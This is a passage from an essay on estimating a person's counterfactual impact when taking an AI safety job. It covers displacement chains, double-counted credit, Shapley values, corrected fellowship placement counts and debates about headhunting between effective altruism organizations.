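Ruth could estimate her net effect in three simpler ways. She could stop after the runner-up, as in the single comparison. She could compare herself with someone who barely gets into the field, here Mei. Or she could ask what one more person is worth to the field, counting only the work that would otherwise go undone. The table compares these estimates with the one from the full chain.

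| What happens | Full chain | Runner-up | Person who barely gets in | One more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel leaves AI safety at once | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Mei drops out at the end | 1.9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Mei takes an added position worth 5 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Nobody else could do the nonprofit's job | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Ruth leaves a university job that stays empty, and Mei drops out | −4.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −6.0 |

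Stopping the estimate after the runner-up works when the runner-up leaves the field or doesn't exist. The estimate depends on whether the employer would have hired someone else, which the employer knows, and on how well that person would have done, which it can only guess. This method fails when the important changes happen elsewhere in the chain.

The comparison with someone who barely gets in needs no information about Daniel. Anyone who has studied or worked in a field probably has some idea of its weakest successful applicants. The resulting estimate is exact if all the jobs in the chain are equally valuable and the last person leaves. But it stays the same throughout the table because it doesn't account for jobs that would have stayed empty or for vacancies that Ruth leaves behind.

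To estimate what one more person is worth, Ruth needs to know which jobs employers can't fill and what displaced people go on to do. A funder that sees many organizations' hiring plans can probably estimate this better than she can. The estimate fails when the gain comes from putting better people in existing jobs.

Adding the first and third estimates works better than using any single estimate, as long as Ruth doesn't count the same work twice, as she would in the fourth row, where both estimates include the same 10 results. If Mei takes the added position, the sum is 1.0 + 3.5 = 4.5, against a true figure of 5.4. In the last row, it is 1.0 − 6.0 = −5.0, against −4.1. The sum leaves out only the small improvements in the middle of the chain, which total 0.9 here.

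In a large field, such as the earlier example with thirty equally valuable jobs, those improvements can make up most of the total. Comparing Ruth with someone who barely gets in would then be the better shortcut, at least if every job would be filled without her.

### When everyone claims the whole effect

When several people or organizations publish estimates of their net effect, the estimates can also add up to more than the total benefit. Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, compares effective altruist charities with the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate groups estimated the deaths from different diseases. For one country, their figures for the four leading causes of death added up to more than the total number of deaths. If a project needs five organizations and each claims all of its benefit, together they claim 500% of the benefit.

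Joey's organization, Charity Science, helped start the charity Fortify Health. The founders were essential, and they believed the support from Charity Science was too. Early donors could make a similar claim.

Both claims can be correct. According to *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, if four organizations are all necessary for a benefit, each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole benefit, and so do the four together. The founders' impact is measured against a world without the founders, and Charity Science's against a world without Charity Science, so adding the two impacts doesn't give the effect of removing both.

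In the comments on Joey's post, someone from 80,000 Hours doubted the problem was common, because people usually do something else useful if one organization is missing. 80,000 Hours rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change. It usually assumed the person would have made the same change anyway, half a year to four years later. Another commenter had asked policy groups how much credit they deserved for a change in the law, and got answers like "40%" that he couldn't interpret. He found it more useful to ask when the change would have happened without them.

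### Sharing the total

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers a method that makes the shares of credit add up to the total. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups can divide what they produce together. A party's Shapley value is the amount it adds when the parties arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

Suppose the parties are the nonprofit, Ruth and Daniel. The nonprofit needs one of the two candidates, and neither has any other useful work to do. Ruth would produce ten results and Daniel nine.

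| Order of arrival | Nonprofit adds | Ruth adds | Daniel adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, Ruth, Daniel | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Nonprofit, Daniel, Ruth | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Ruth, nonprofit, Daniel | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth, Daniel, nonprofit | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Daniel, nonprofit, Ruth | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Daniel, Ruth, nonprofit | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Counted separately, the nonprofit's net effect is 10, Ruth's is 1 and Daniel's is 0, which adds up to 11 even though there are only ten results. The Shapley values add up to 10, but Daniel's is 1.5 even though he did no work, because he could have filled the job if Ruth hadn't been there.

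The employer gets more credit when there are more applicants. If *n* idle applicants are equally good, the employer's share is *n*/(*n* + 1), because it gets all the credit unless it happens to arrive first. In Sempere's example of a job worth 100 with seven such applicants, the employer should get 87.5 and each applicant about 1.8. (Sempere gives 85.71 and 2.38, the figures for six applicants.) He concludes that much of the impact belongs to whoever created the position. That seems reasonable when good applicants are plentiful, but it depends on their having nothing else useful to do.

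Sempere also recommends Shapley values for making decisions. He imagines twenty people who can either work together on a project worth 100, which needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. If each assumes that the others will join, each counts the full 100 as their own impact, so they all choose the joint project. They would have produced 200 by working separately. Shapley values avoid this mistake by dividing the credit, so that each person's share of the joint project is only 5. But the twenty could also avoid it by talking and comparing the two totals.

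A smaller share can also lead someone to the wrong choice. Suppose Daniel can take an added position worth 5, where he produces 4.5 results, and nobody else could do that job. If Ruth joins the nonprofit, the total is 14.5, and the same method gives the nonprofit 5.75, Daniel 5.25 and Ruth 3.5. Now suppose Ruth could instead do her own project worth 4. If she compared that with her share of 3.5, she would choose the project, Daniel would work at the nonprofit, and the total would be only 13. She would choose correctly if she compared 4 with her net effect at the nonprofit, which is 5.5.

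A defender of Shapley values could reply that she has misapplied them. If the nonprofit and Daniel will respond predictably whatever she does, she should treat their behavior as fixed and calculate a value only for herself. That value is 5.5, so the two methods give the same answer here. On this view, Shapley values add something only when several parties are still deciding what to do.

They also depend on who counts as a separate party. Sempere describes an organization that sends vaccination reminders in an Indian state, so that 500,000 more people get vaccinated. For the same work, the organization's share is 250,000 if the government counts as a single party, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary.

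The method also requires knowing what each possible group would have produced, as Côté and Steuwer (2022) point out in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*. This is easy in their example of two farmers moving a rock that neither could lift alone, but for many social changes, nobody knows how many people it would take. Ruth's share also depends on what Daniel would have produced at the nonprofit, so sharing the credit doesn't remove the need to guess about the runner-up.

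### Correcting a placement count

Suppose a fellowship reports that 80 of its fellows got junior research jobs in AI safety. If 30% would have found such jobs anyway, that leaves 56 placements. Suppose also that 5% of the jobs would have stayed empty, and that displaced people are three times as likely to leave the field as to find an added position. These figures are invented, though the last two fall within the rough ranges for junior research jobs.

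| | People |
|---|---|
| Placements the fellowship reports | 80 |
| Fellows who would have been hired anyway | 24 |
| Placements due to the fellowship | 56 |
| Fellows who fill jobs that would have stayed empty | about 3 |
| Fellows who start a displacement chain | about 53 |
| Chains that end in an added position | about 13 |
| Extra people in AI safety | about 16 |

The fellowship adds about 16 people, a fifth of the number it reports. If between 10% and 60% of the fellows would have been hired anyway, and each remaining placement adds between 0.1 and 0.55 people, the fellowship could add from about 3 to 40 people.

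The share who would have been hired anyway is one of the largest unknowns. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Chris Clay assembled more than 600 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, and in January 2024 he publicly asked for an estimate of this share. Nobody seems to have produced one.

Even the reported number of placements can be unclear. In one call for applications, MATS gives its 80% placement rate right after its total of 446 fellows, which suggests 357 placements. But another call limits the rate to alumni who graduated before 2025, and the total may include more recent fellows.

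The number of extra people also leaves out some of the benefit. If the 24 fellows each start a year earlier because of the program, and the other 56 each work in the field for five years, that makes 304 years of work, or about 87 after displacement. Counting all 80 as five-year placements would suggest 400. The fellows may also be better than the people they displace. If each of the 53 is a tenth better, this adds the equivalent of about five workers while they hold those jobs.

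The funder, the fellowship and the employers could each report the same 16 extra people, for a total of 48. If all three were necessary in every case, Shapley values would split the credit equally, at about five people each. Apollo Research's work may already be double-counted in this way, since Apollo presumably needed Hobbhahn as much as it needed MATS, and each could claim all of its work.

A funder that pays for more than one step has to be especially careful not to count the same value twice. A commenter on Joey's post gives an example that also fits training. Suppose a fellowship costs $600,000, salaries for its graduates cost another $600,000, and the resulting work is worth $1 million but needs both. If the salaries are certain to be paid, funding the fellowship looks like getting $1 million of work for $600,000. Funding the salaries looks equally good if the fellowship is certain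 to run. But a funder that pays for both spends $1.2 million on work worth $1 million.

### Recruiting from another safety organization

An employer's own hiring figures can mislead in the same way. Suppose a nonprofit fills ten new posts with researchers from other safety organizations. Each time a safety organization loses someone, it has a 40% chance of hiring a newcomer to the field, a 30% chance of recruiting from another safety organization, and a 30% chance of leaving the job empty. Recruiting from another safety organization only moves the vacancy, so 57% of vacancies (0.4/0.7) eventually bring in a newcomer. The nonprofit gains ten researchers, but the field gains only 5.7 on average, because 4.3 jobs elsewhere stay empty.

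Whether recruiting helps the field depends on what the nonprofit would have done otherwise. If it would have left its posts empty, recruiting adds 5.7 people to the field. If it could have hired ten capable newcomers instead, recruiting leaves the field with 4.3 fewer people than hiring them would have. If each empty job would have produced six results a year, each recruit would need to produce about 2.6 more a year than a newcomer to make up for the loss, even if every replacement is as good as the person who left. The chains include ten refilled jobs on average, so if each takes six months to fill, the field also loses five years of work.

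In *Is Headhunting within EA Appropriate?*, the chief economist of IDinsight, a global development nonprofit, complained that recruiters from the effective altruism community had approached several of his key staff. He argued that headhunting does no good overall if it solves one organization's staffing problem by creating the same problem at an equally good one.

Many of the replies defended recruiters. An employer at Lightcone, another organization in the community, wanted its staff to hear about jobs they might prefer and objected to treating them like children. Someone else had left academia partly because it seemed easy to change jobs within the community, so a rule against recruiting could also discourage newcomers. Luisa, who worked on headhunting at 80,000 Hours, said the organization sometimes approached people at allied organizations but had less reason to push them because it wasn't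 paid per placement.

Other commenters thought the strongest objection was the time training takes. For the first year or two, a new graduate may take up more of an organization's time than they save. If other employers then hire the people it has trained, the organization may stop training beginners. This would be especially bad for AI safety, where senior people already have little time to supervise. But the training isn't wasted if the person goes on to do work that the first employer also values. Lightcone asks staff who accept a permanent job after a trial to try to stay for two years, unless they find something that seems to do more good.

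Commenters warned that employers could break American competition law by agreeing, even informally, not to recruit one another's staff. One linked to a report that Apple, Google and other companies had paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit over such agreements.

The economist later accepted that organizations should be free to hire from one another, and said the recruiters he had seen were respectful and didn't mislead anyone. He still wanted them to inform people without trying to persuade them, and to be very careful about suggesting that a new job would do more good. One commenter replied that recruiters should make exactly that argument. The economist also suggested warning the current employer. This would give the employer a chance to improve the job, but it could expose someone who was only considering a move.

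He thought funders had an extra responsibility because they usually pay more than the organizations they support. He also thought paid headhunters should favor people in less valuable jobs. To follow that advice, a headhunter would need to know whether the current employer could find a replacement. Someone in a valuable job with three good successors may be a better person to recruit than someone in a less valuable job with none.
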